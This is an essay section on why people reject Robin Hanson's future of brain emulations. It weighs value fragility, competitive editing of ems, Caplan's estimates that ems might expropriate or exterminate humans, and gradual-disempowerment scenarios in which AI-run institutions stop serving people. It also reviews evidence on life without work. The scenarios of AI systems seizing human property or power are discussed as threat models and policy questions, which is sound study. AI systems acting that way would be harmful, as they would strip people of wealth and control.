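Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* offers a reason why losing a single trait might be disastrous, though it is about the goals we might give to powerful minds, and competition plays little part in it. He imagines a mind with every human value except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and repeats it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of helping a friend but doesn't care whether the friend exists. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, though he isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

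If he is right, ems could keep nearly all of human nature and still create a worthless world. But his examples may exaggerate the danger in an economy of many competing minds, because each involves a single mind pursuing one goal without limit. A person who never gets bored would be a little odd, but few people would call their life worthless.

### Hanson's defence of the busy mind

Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Alexander values leisure over work so strongly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human or morally valuable. Hanson argues that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, citing Alexander himself, who writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding job. He doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's interest in sex and his wandering thoughts would make him much more productive. He thinks employers in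 an em economy would want many copies of Alexander more or less as he is.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks hard work makes a life worthless. But Alexander is worried about workers who can't care about anything else, and people usually admire a workaholic who cares what the work is for.

Hanson also argues that the human mind is built to be useful. Its habits helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to repair and reuse them than to design new ones. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that people miss when they focus on the current task. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships.

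Rest is a difficult case for him. According to a passage from his book quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. An employer has to accept those breaks from a human, but can save a copy of an em when it is fresh, run the copy until it tires, delete it and start again.

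Alexander describes an em surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember yesterday's patients, so one good night's sleep could serve for every day of work. He also imagines an em who is always on holiday and makes a thousand copies each morning, which work for twenty-four hours and are gone the next day. They all remember a life of leisure, but 99.9% of the company's ems are working at any moment. The company gets the benefits of rest even though almost none of its ems are resting, at least in jobs that don't require remembering the previous day.

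Competition might also remove boredom while preserving the exploration it motivates in people. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that boredom is one way to make a mind explore, and that an ideal agent could explore without it.

Bostrom doubts a related hope, that play, music and romance might survive because they show off qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. He argues that minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and that an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. Showing off can also be wasteful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

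Hanson says it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose, and he doesn't promise that human traits will last in the long term. He insists only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early in the em era.

### A ten per cent saving

One of Hanson's readers replied that a small improvement would be enough. The reader argued that no company would refuse an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that the researchers who designed it could collect a share of its wages across a whole industry.

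To see how quickly such an em could spread, suppose that an ordinary em costs $10 a day to run, and that an edited em, whose thoughts never wander, does the same work for $9. An employer with $90 can run nine ordinary ems or ten edited ones. Suppose also that in each round of hiring, the number of edited ems for every ordinary em grows by that proportion, 10/9. If edited ems start as 1% of the population, then after n rounds

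edited ems ÷ ordinary ems = (1/99) × (10/9)ⁿ

After 50 rounds, edited ems make up about 66% of the population. If each round lasts one year of an em's life, and ems run at 1,000 times human speed, the 50 rounds take about eighteen days of ordinary time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest saving can change most of the population without anybody intending it.

The calculation assumes that the edit does no harm to the em's work. Suppose instead that ems whose thoughts never wander overlook problems and so produce less. Employers would then compare the amount of work they get for each dollar, with these results:

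| Output lost because of the edit | Edited share after 50 rounds | Edited share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 13% | 69% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 0.06% | 0.003% |

So the same edit can take over or die out, depending on whether wandering thoughts do an employer more good than harm. Hanson and Alexander disagree mainly about that, and neither has measured it. It would be hard to measure in people because nobody can remove just that trait from a worker and compare the results.

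In the 5% row, wandering thoughts are useful but still mostly disappear, because their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. This is a problem for Hanson, who needs to show that the benefits of the traits we value outweigh their drawbacks at roughly their present strength, not only that these traits help. Alexander's argument requires that edits can remove a trait without much damage to the rest of the mind.

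People could also stop edited ems from spreading in the first case by taxing each one $1 a day. Bostrom suggests taxes and subsidies of this kind, but he thinks they would fail if only some regions adopted them, because the other regions would produce more and eventually win. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It might be a democratic world government, or even a moral code that almost everyone shared and enforced. He warns that trying to create one could lead to permanent global oppression.

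### Whether anyone would be there

How bad the loss would be also depends on whether the new minds are conscious. If they are, a world of edited ems is full of people, though their lives may be narrower than ours, whereas a world of unconscious ems may contain nobody. Bostrom thinks there is no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. His outsourcing scenario is a catastrophe because the machines feel nothing.

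Caplan doubts that any machine would feel anything. He writes on Econlib (2016) that if AIs only simulate thoughts and feelings, it is nonsense to talk about their welfare, and that preferring a world of trillions of AIs and no humans to the present one "could well be the greatest normative error ever made". In an earlier argument on Econlib, he says that a real brain could put out a fire if someone poured it over the flames. He sees no more reason to think a program simulating that brain would be conscious than to think it could put out the fire.

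His comparison works if consciousness is like wetness, but not if it is more like arithmetic, because a simulated calculator really does add. A commenter on Econlib (2016) asked why ems would be perfect substitutes for human minds in every respect except consciousness. Caplan could answer that employers pay for what a worker does, and that a machine might do all of it without feeling anything, but he would then have to explain what a biological brain adds.

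He also thinks the issue explains a gap in *The Age of Em*. He estimates on Econlib that only about 2% of the book covers the lives of biological humans, and in his 2016 reply to Hanson there, he says this neglect makes sense only if ems are literally conscious. Hanson denied that the book takes a philosophical position and said that very little happens to humans during the em era.

Caplan then asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10 (Econlib, 2016). Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the em era, which he thinks offers a decent chance of continuing further, and said the score would fall only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

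Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems could not make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm", because the total value of the future is huge. This is consistent with his scores, since the fall is 1% of the distance between the worst future and the best. If that distance were worth a million times as much as all human lives so far, the fall would be a loss worth ten thousand times as much as those lives. But Caplan has understood the ranking correctly, because Hanson scored a world of ems without humans far higher than a world of humans without AI.

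Hanson added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think that a mind has to be made of oxygen atoms. This is a little unfair, since Caplan's point is that feelings require a biological brain. If he is right, the ems that Hanson counts have no welfare, and nothing in the 4.9 world makes up for the loss of the humans.

Alexander's position is less clear. He isn't sure what it would mean for heavily edited ems to be conscious, because they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. At the end of his review, he suggests that the Ascended Economy might be morally neutral, since its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently content. Ordinary humans might live comfortably on their investments in something like Amish communities. For these humans, an economy of unconscious machines could be better than one of conscious drudges, because the machines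 couldn't suffer.

Bostrom would still call it a disaster. He argues that even if the number of people with worthwhile lives did not fall, their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported many more such lives.

Most people may share Caplan's intuition about machines. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He mentions *Twilight Zone* episodes in which people's feelings change at once when someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. Listeners who react this way would picture Hanson's future as a few rich humans surrounded by equipment. Hearing more about the ems' friendships and holidays probably wouldn't make that future seem less empty to them.

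## The view that people without economic value would lose their property and power

Some people who reject Hanson's future may doubt that humans would stay rich in it. They may expect that people whom nobody needs will eventually lose their property and their say in government, whatever they are told now. If so, their reaction needs no special explanation, because nearly everyone has ordinary reasons for not wanting to be poor and powerless.

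Hanson and Caplan debated whether ems (computer emulations of human brains) would take what humans own. More recent writers worry that governments and companies could gradually stop serving people, even if no machine turned hostile.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson thinks humans could keep a lot of land, shares, bonds and patents, because they originally own everything the em economy grows from. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson compares these humans to retirees. We don't kill retirees and take their possessions, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems we rely on, and partly because many of us have ties to them. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they shared those systems with humans and still had human friends and relatives.

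Hanson sees one weakness in the comparison, since workers today expect to retire but ems don't expect to become human. He answers that ems retire too, and that retired ems are vulnerable in similar ways, so an em who supports robbing humans sets a dangerous precedent. This argument works only if ems see retired ems and humans as alike. A law that confiscated property from biological humans alone would leave em savings untouched, and governments have often robbed an unpopular minority while protecting everyone else's property.

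Owning the em economy might also give humans less control than it seems to. When a reader on Econlib asked whether humans would control the ems from the start, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. This answer is a problem for Caplan's comparison of humans to shareholders, which assumes that shareholders are in charge.

### Caplan's estimate

Caplan's objection to the retiree hope is that ems live so fast. They experience millennia in a single human year, so many generations of ems would have the chance to rob humans before the year was out. Suppose that each generation has only a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that about 100 generations pass in a year. The chance that at least one of them does it is

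1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%, which Caplan rounds to "around 40%". Over two years, the longest that Hanson expects the em era to last, it rises to 63%.

Caplan chose the 0.5% figure to look small, and nobody has any data on it. The number of generations is also questionable. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year contains 1,000 em years, so 100 generations would last ten years each. If generations lasted thirty years, there would be about 33, and the chance of expropriation would fall to 15%.

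The formula also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that each generation's decision is independent of the others. The risk might fall over time, as each generation that respects human property makes the habit stronger. It might rise as ems forget their human relatives and notice that humans contribute nothing. And generations of ems would probably behave alike, since Hanson expects most of them to be copies of the same few hundred people. If one generation is unwilling to rob humans, the next probably is too. All the cases below give the first generation a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans:

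| Assumption | Chance of expropriation within a year |
|---|---|
| Constant risk, 100 generations | 39% |
| Constant risk, 33 generations | 15% |
| Risk falls by 5% of its value each generation, 100 generations | 9% |
| Risk rises by 2% of its value each generation, 100 generations | 79% |
| A 5% chance that ems are hostile, with a 10% risk per generation if they are and none if they aren't, 100 generations | 5% |

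So a person who accepts Caplan's 0.5% could reasonably reach almost any figure between 5% and 79%, and even 5% is a high probability for an event that would ruin everyone alive.

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic in his reply, which Caplan printed on Bet On It. He said Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He wanted to know what was wrong with his own argument, which implied that humans would probably lose everything about a year into the em era.

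Caplan doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks employers would select ems so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat, and he hopes the em world comes. He thinks the 40% follows from Hanson's premises. In his view, people alive now would be pleased to live in the em world as Hanson describes it, but horrified by the one Hanson's reasoning leads to. Someone who finds Hanson's description of ems convincing but not his hope about retirees could therefore reject the forecast without disliking anything Hanson says humans would gain.

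After their debate at the Soho Forum, Caplan also wrote on Econlib that Hanson had "eventually admitted" to thinking there was a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and that he wasn't sure what he had actually said. If he meant "at most", his own estimate could be much lower than 30%. The 30% is also for extermination, while Caplan's 40% is for expropriation, which humans might survive. Another commenter recalled an interview in which Hanson gave 30% for a different claim, that the em world would arrive this century.

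### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their position without anyone attacking them. Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising it. In this scenario, AI systems replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. Governments come to rely on AI too, and become more effective while ordinary people lose their part in running them. AI-generated material fills the culture, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually the change is effectively irreversible.

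People might lose their power even while elections continue and nobody wishes them harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and repeatedly bypass it. Each time, people get less practice at making decisions, until they no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge them. They keep their votes and formal authority, but these have little effect.

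*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for calling this loss permanent. People must lose their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of getting it back. We delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the rules, so a country with an automated tax office would not meet this test if its voters could still replace the system. The paper also allows that people might be numerous and prosperous after losing their influence for good, in which case guaranteeing their wealth would not answer the objection.

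In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more on what governments and companies stand to gain. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, did their programmers' laundry because the programmers could leave. Once AI does the work, looking after people no longer brings a return, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

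To see how the two reasons interact, suppose a ruler spends $5,000 a year on each citizen's health and schooling, and each citizen pays an extra $7,000 in tax as a result, so the spending pays for itself. When machines take over the work, the extra tax disappears, and the ruler could save $5,000 per citizen by stopping. But suppose staying in office is worth $50,000 per citizen to him, and stopping would raise his chance of losing office by 20 percentage points. His expected loss from stopping would be $10,000 per citizen, so he keeps paying. If surveillance and armed drones reduce the added risk to 2 percentage points, the expected loss falls to $1,000, and he stops.

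These numbers are invented, but countries that depend on oil have faced a similar choice. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think a major cause is that the rulers get their money from these resources and have little reason to invest in their people.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who still ruled them in 2014 took power. In Oman, the child death rate fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty.

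Neither ruler depended much on his people's labour, so labour can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it reassuring, because the ruler still has a reason to neglect people, he can return to repression once the danger has passed, and AI could help him detect and defeat nearly any uprising.

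*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, also uses oil states as a warning, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths in Oman. The evidence on oil states suggests that when people's work brings their rulers little revenue, how they fare depends on what else restrains those rulers, and some of these people do quite well.

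Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff the army and the civil service. They also argue that customers' preference for humans in some jobs wouldn't be enough to preserve those jobs. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but if nobody has a reason to fund schools and the parents have no income, nobody will pay the teacher. Businesses in such an economy could still sell their goods to humans, as Alexander's critics insisted they must, but the only customers might be the few people who own the machines.

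### Ownership, taxes and votes

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* "unconvincing as stated", because some humans will still own capital after wages disappear, and it will bring them a significant income. This is a good objection to the claim that humans as a whole would lose economic power. But the post also says that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity, so the objection doesn't address Drago and Laine's worry about everyone else.

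One of Caplan's readers argued that people who own nothing couldn't end up worse off. If the owners of the machines refuse to trade, those who own nothing can keep working for each other, and they gain if the owners do trade or give things away. This argument, like Restrepo's zone without AGI, works only if something stops the owners from taking the land and energy that everyone else needs.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, defends a plan for AI-run companies against the objection that these companies would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, so governments could tax the companies and redistribute the money, especially to people who lose their jobs. For other kinds of disempowerment, it relies on politics, since humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

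The two sides disagree about whether votes would still work, so the reply assumes much of what it needs to prove, even though automation doesn't cancel anyone's vote. Drago and Laine also think a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind countries that didn't. They cite an argument by McInnes and colleagues that states can keep only the social arrangements that survive competition with other states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. If cheap drones can win wars without soldiers, governments may again have little need for the public's support.

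Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes probably the best reply to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, losing influence makes it easier to lose more, and almost nobody fights back. Historically, though, people have organised, gone into politics and changed course. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

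Jedlička argues that fear of powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society before the AI arrives. People act on what they expect, as in a bank run, where customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. If he is right, people's rejection of these futures could help prevent them. He claims only that more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios include, not that the conflict would end well.

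Jedlička's reply depends heavily on timing. People have leverage now because they can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve in the army, but they might have very little once machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight the wars. *Position* therefore concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. Jedlička could be right if people resist early enough, but if they wait until the loss is obvious, Kulveit and colleagues could be right.

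### Norway and pensioners

Norway is the best-known example of a resource-rich state that treats its people well. Drago and Laine describe it as a "resource miracle", with a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. They attribute this to good government alone. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

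That is encouraging for today's democracies, which would be in Norway's position if AI replaced most workers tomorrow. Drago and Laine are less hopeful because they say few states are like Norway was when it found oil. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with little corruption and a press that watched the government closely. They also say that 2024 was the nineteenth consecutive year in which freedom declined worldwide.

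Norway has also never had to manage without its workers. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs people to earn and pay most of the rest. Even Norway's oil fund would not support everyone comfortably at today's rates of growth. At a 4% annual return, a $300,000 share would pay $12,000 a year.

Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support a different version of the curse, in which oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing. His argument weakens any general belief that resources ruin countries, though a country could have plenty of factories and still neglect its people.

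Pensioners are in some ways a closer match for Hanson's retirees, since most have stopped working and live on savings and transfers, and they have hardly lost their influence. A digest in The Political Quarterly describes an electorate "intent on protecting the real value of their pensions", and governments that respond by keeping inflation low and investing too little in human capital. If this is right, voters who no longer work can make a government protect their incomes even when educating the young would bring it a better return. Drago and Laine expect governments to stop providing this kind of protection.

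The evidence from pensioners is weaker than it looks. Another contribution to The Political Quarterly points out that older people don't all agree and may not vote consistently enough to get what they want. Low inflation also suited some businesses, so pensioners may have influenced it less than the digest suggests. Older people's position is also open to challenge. Lit Hub's *How to Put an End to Problem of American Gerontocracy* says that compassion and care for the old are bound up with their "disempowerment and expropriation", and it treats the power and wealth of older Americans as an obstacle to extending that care to everyone.

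Pensioners also have advantages that humans in an em world would lack. Nearly every worker hopes to become a pensioner, and many have parents who already are. Pensioners make up a large share of voters, and the soldiers and officials who carry out government decisions are people much like their own children. Ems would soon vastly outnumber humans, so if ems could vote, humans would be a tiny minority of the electorate. If only humans could vote, an electorate with no workers in it could vote as today's pensioners do, as long as the machines running the state kept obeying it.

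### What a guarantee would change

If people reject these futures because they expect to lose their property and power, credible guarantees of ownership and political voice should remove most of the objection. People who dislike the future because it is strange would still dislike it with those guarantees. So would people who share Alexander's fear for the ems, because guarantees for humans would not protect edited workers.

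Researchers could test this by describing the same future to four groups. One group would hear nothing about guarantees, and the other three would hear that humans keep secure ownership of property, a secure say in government, or both. Separating the two guarantees is important because a real say in government would also let humans keep deciding how things turn out, which might satisfy people who mainly want humanity to matter. If guaranteed ownership alone removed the objection, fear of poverty would be the better explanation.

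The researchers would also have to ask whether people believed the guarantee. The audiences who objected to Hanson's talks had heard only that humans could own most of the em world "for a while", so they may have shared Caplan's suspicion of the hope that humans could live like retirees.

Such a guarantee may be impossible to give. Drago and Laine say that people should worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power". They don't think abundance solves the problem, because greed and competition have no natural limit. They would rather keep people economically relevant by building AI that helps people do their work and giving everyone control over their own AI. On their account, people who object to losing their economic relevance are objecting to losing what makes other promises believable. A survey could still ask people to imagine a guarantee that never fails,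 but some of them would probably judge the future as if it might fail.

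## The view that people need to be needed, and the evidence on life without paid work

Some people would object to Hanson's future even if humans had, and trusted, a guarantee of property and political voice that could never fail. They think that even a rich and secure person loses something when nothing depends on their effort, which is what Restrepo meant when he wrote that nobody would miss us. This might explain why Hanson's audiences kept complaining even after they accepted that humans would be rich.

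### Keynes and the idle rich

The British economist John Maynard Keynes described the problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. They could then satisfy every need that doesn't depend on how well their neighbours are doing. Their desire to be superior to other people might never be satisfied, but they would no longer have to struggle to subsist.

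Keynes hoped people would benefit from a world of plenty, but he also thought of the change "with dread". He believed evolution had shaped people's deepest instincts for the struggle to survive, so plenty would take away their "traditional purpose". He thought people long for leisure only until they get it, and he quoted an epitaph that an old charwoman wrote for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever and ever.

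Keynes's evidence was mostly his impression of the rich. He wrote that the wives of well-off men no longer had to cook, clean or mend, but that many could find nothing they enjoyed more. He called the wealthy an "advance guard" for everyone else, and judged that most of those with an independent income but no duties or ties had "failed disastrously". He gave no figures, and unhappy rich people may simply have been more noticeable than contented ones.

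Keynes proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He also thought it would make sense to keep working for the benefit of others after meeting one's own needs. Both ideas require some work that is worth a person's time. Keynes thought farms, mines and factories might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then used, but in the future Hanson describes, employers would have no reason to pay a person a living wage for even fifteen hours a week.

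Keynes blames instinct for the problem, but he also says people have been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". The difference matters because the effects of training could fade within a few generations, while an instinct probably wouldn't. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a blogger's review of Bostrom's book, favours the training explanation. The reviewer points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and suspects that Western academics are mistaking a feature of their own culture for a permanent human need.

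### Losing a job and losing the point of trying

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. A review by the philosopher Hammerton (2024), also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. "Shallow redundancy" means that machines have taken people's jobs, though people can still learn a language or train for a race. "Deep redundancy" means that people have no practical reason to make an effort at anything, even for themselves. For example, tiny robots could keep a person's body fit during sleep, and an AI could edit new knowledge directly into the brain.

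Hanson's scenario mostly involves shallow redundancy. His retired humans could not earn a living by working, but they would still have to run to get fit. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy "relatively superficial" as a problem and thinks a leisure culture could solve it by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive and says Bostrom supports it with historical examples.

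The objection from deep redundancy is harder to answer. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom concedes that people could not meet this condition if their efforts were entirely redundant. He may be conceding too much, because someone who cooks dinner for a friend has fed the friend, even if a machine could have cooked a better one. Redundant efforts would fail Metz's condition only if producing value required making the world better than it would otherwise have been.

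Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, perhaps better than they can now. He adds that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, and that AI could design absorbing challenges to give people an "artificial purpose". Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, so readers can't tell whether the compensation is large enough.

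*A Solved World*, another review, published in Arena Magazine, mentions an idea that responds more directly to people who want to be needed. Bostrom calls it the "gift of purpose", which a friend gives you by requiring you, personally, to do something. For example, a woman who wants her brother at her wedding will not accept a machine in his place. But if she invents a task just to make him feel useful, he may feel worse when he finds out.

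In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), John Danaher, a legal scholar at the National University of Ireland, Galway, asks what people would do with their lives without work, setting aside the question of who gets the money. In an earlier podcast, IEET's *Does Life Have Meaning in a World Without Work?* (2015), he raised the possibility that machines would sideline humans completely. He wondered whether playing games and pursuing beauty would then be the best people could hope for, or whether they could stay relevant by integrating with their technology.

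In Mindscape's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia*, an interview about his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher described a future in which creativity could flourish once people no longer had to earn a living. He goes further in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, defending withdrawal from economic life as a route to a good life and using the example of the hikikomori, people in Japan who shut themselves away from society. They are an odd model for human flourishing, though he says he doesn't want to trivialise what many see as a serious mental health condition.

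*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that widespread automation would leave an "achievement gap", but rejects his suggestion that game-like activities could fill it. It argues that a life without wage work loses certain sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. A writer in the New Statesman is more pessimistic, and thinks a society without work would damage people's relationships with each other and with their surroundings. On this view, more games and challenges would not help much, because people would still have fewer reasons to rely on one another.

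### Caplan's shareholder

Caplan answers the worry about wages by comparing people who no longer work to General Motors shareholders, who don't assemble the cars themselves, but he assumes that these people will be owners. His comparison doesn't address political power, since the shareholders can vote in elections as citizens no matter who builds the cars.

The remaining loss was that what humans do would no longer largely decide how things go. People would lose both influence and usefulness, and they often have one without the other. A night nurse may have little say in how her hospital runs, but her patients depend on her. A majority shareholder can replace the board of directors, but the company would do just as well if someone else held his shares. Caplan's comparison shows that people can keep influence without doing any of the work, at least if owners really control what they own, but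 it doesn't show that anyone would need them.

Caplan thinks it would be silly to pity such shareholders, but Keynes pitied people rather like them. Many shareholders today also have children, causes or businesses that rely on them. On Bet On It, Caplan asks how happy humans would be as "fabulously wealthy people of leisure", how many children they would have and how they would compete for status. His comparison assumes that they would be happy.

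### Marienthal and three later comparisons

The best-known study of life without work took place in Marienthal, a village in Lower Austria whose textile factory had closed. According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. Lazarsfeld, who directed them, wrote that all but eighty of its 1,500 inhabitants were without work. The university puts unemployment lower, at about half of the workers, with three quarters of families affected.

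The villagers had far more free time than before and seem to have done less with it. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), the book that came out of the study, has a chapter on the meaning of time. Oeser, summarizing the findings, reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch, that people came late even to meals, and that the debating and political clubs disappeared. Beaumont, in an abstract of the book, says that people left the free library's books unread. He gives the proportions as 69% resigned, 23% unbroken, and 8% desperate and apathetic. Some things improved. Villagers settled old feuds and, though many were short of food, grew flowers on at least a sixth of each garden plot.

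The main problem with the Marienthal evidence is that the villagers lost their wages, routine, position and usefulness at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from poverty. One woman did say she wanted to go back to the factory "not only for the money". Accounts also conflict, with Beaumont saying that health improved and Oeser saying that low incomes made it much worse. The historian Clavey (2019) argues that the researchers were taking part in Austrian Marxist debates about the prospects of the working class, which may have influenced what they looked for.

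Later studies use comparisons in which fewer of these things change at once. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, gave some refugees a job and others the same money without one. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went directly from long-term unemployment into retirement.

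| Comparison | Income | Daily routine | Social standing | Use to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal, before and after the closure | Fell | Broke down | Probably fell | Fell |
| Swedes who won large prizes or small ones | Higher with large prizes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Refugees with a job or with equal cash | Same | Changed a little | Higher in the family for men with a job | Probably higher with a job |
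| Germans, before and after retiring from unemployment | Rose slightly | Same | Rose, on the researchers' account | Probably the same |

### Money

Lindqvist and his colleagues could separate the effect of money from the effect of being the sort of person who gets rich, because chance decided how much each player won. They collected survey answers from 3,362 people and compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize. A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. This small effect showed no sign of fading over the years. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $800,000 would raise life satisfaction by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

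Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* says that the index of mental health included a question about feeling important. The index did not fall, though it might have if wealth by itself made people feel superfluous. But few of the winners could have lived on their prizes without working. Only 415 of them had won more than $200,000, a sum that yields $8,000 a year at a 4% return, while the average player had earned about $35,000 from work in the year before the draw. The results count against the idea that money makes people miserable, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when people stop working.

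Hussam and her colleagues tested work more directly. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment, and assigned them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

- People in a control group received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a five-minute survey.
- People in a cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey.
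- People in a work group received 150 taka for each day of work. They worked three days a week on average, so they also earned about 450 taka a week.

The job was to walk around the neighbourhood four times a day and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day and seven and a half hours a week, half the weekly work Keynes thought would satisfy most people.

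The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and control over one's life into a single index. Compared with the control group, the job raised the index by 0.21 and the cash raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. On these figures, money explains less than a third of the job's effect. The average refugee had savings of only 195 taka, so the cash was not a trivial sum. Life satisfaction was an exception and rose clearly in both the job and cash groups. In the Swedish results, too, money improved how people judged their lives more than it improved their mood.

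After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including none. Almost all of them (97%) wanted the extra week, 73% of those would do it for nothing, and 78% of those chose unpaid work over 200 taka for answering a brief survey. Multiplying these shares implies that about 55% of all the workers preferred unpaid work to the money, although Hussam and colleagues' published abstract gives 66%. Some workers may have hoped that working for free would lead to another job, but the researchers had told them it wouldn't, and giving some workers a certificate to show future employers made no difference to their well-being.

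### Daily routine

There is only weak later evidence for the idea, suggested by the stories from Marienthal, that people deteriorate without a timetable. Hussam and her colleagues gave some workers a calendar showing all their working days and told others their schedule only week by week, and the calendar had no effect. This isn't a very strong test of routine, since even the workers without a calendar had to make their rounds four times each working day. The refugees who had been most idle before the experiment did not benefit more than the rest, so relief from boredom doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

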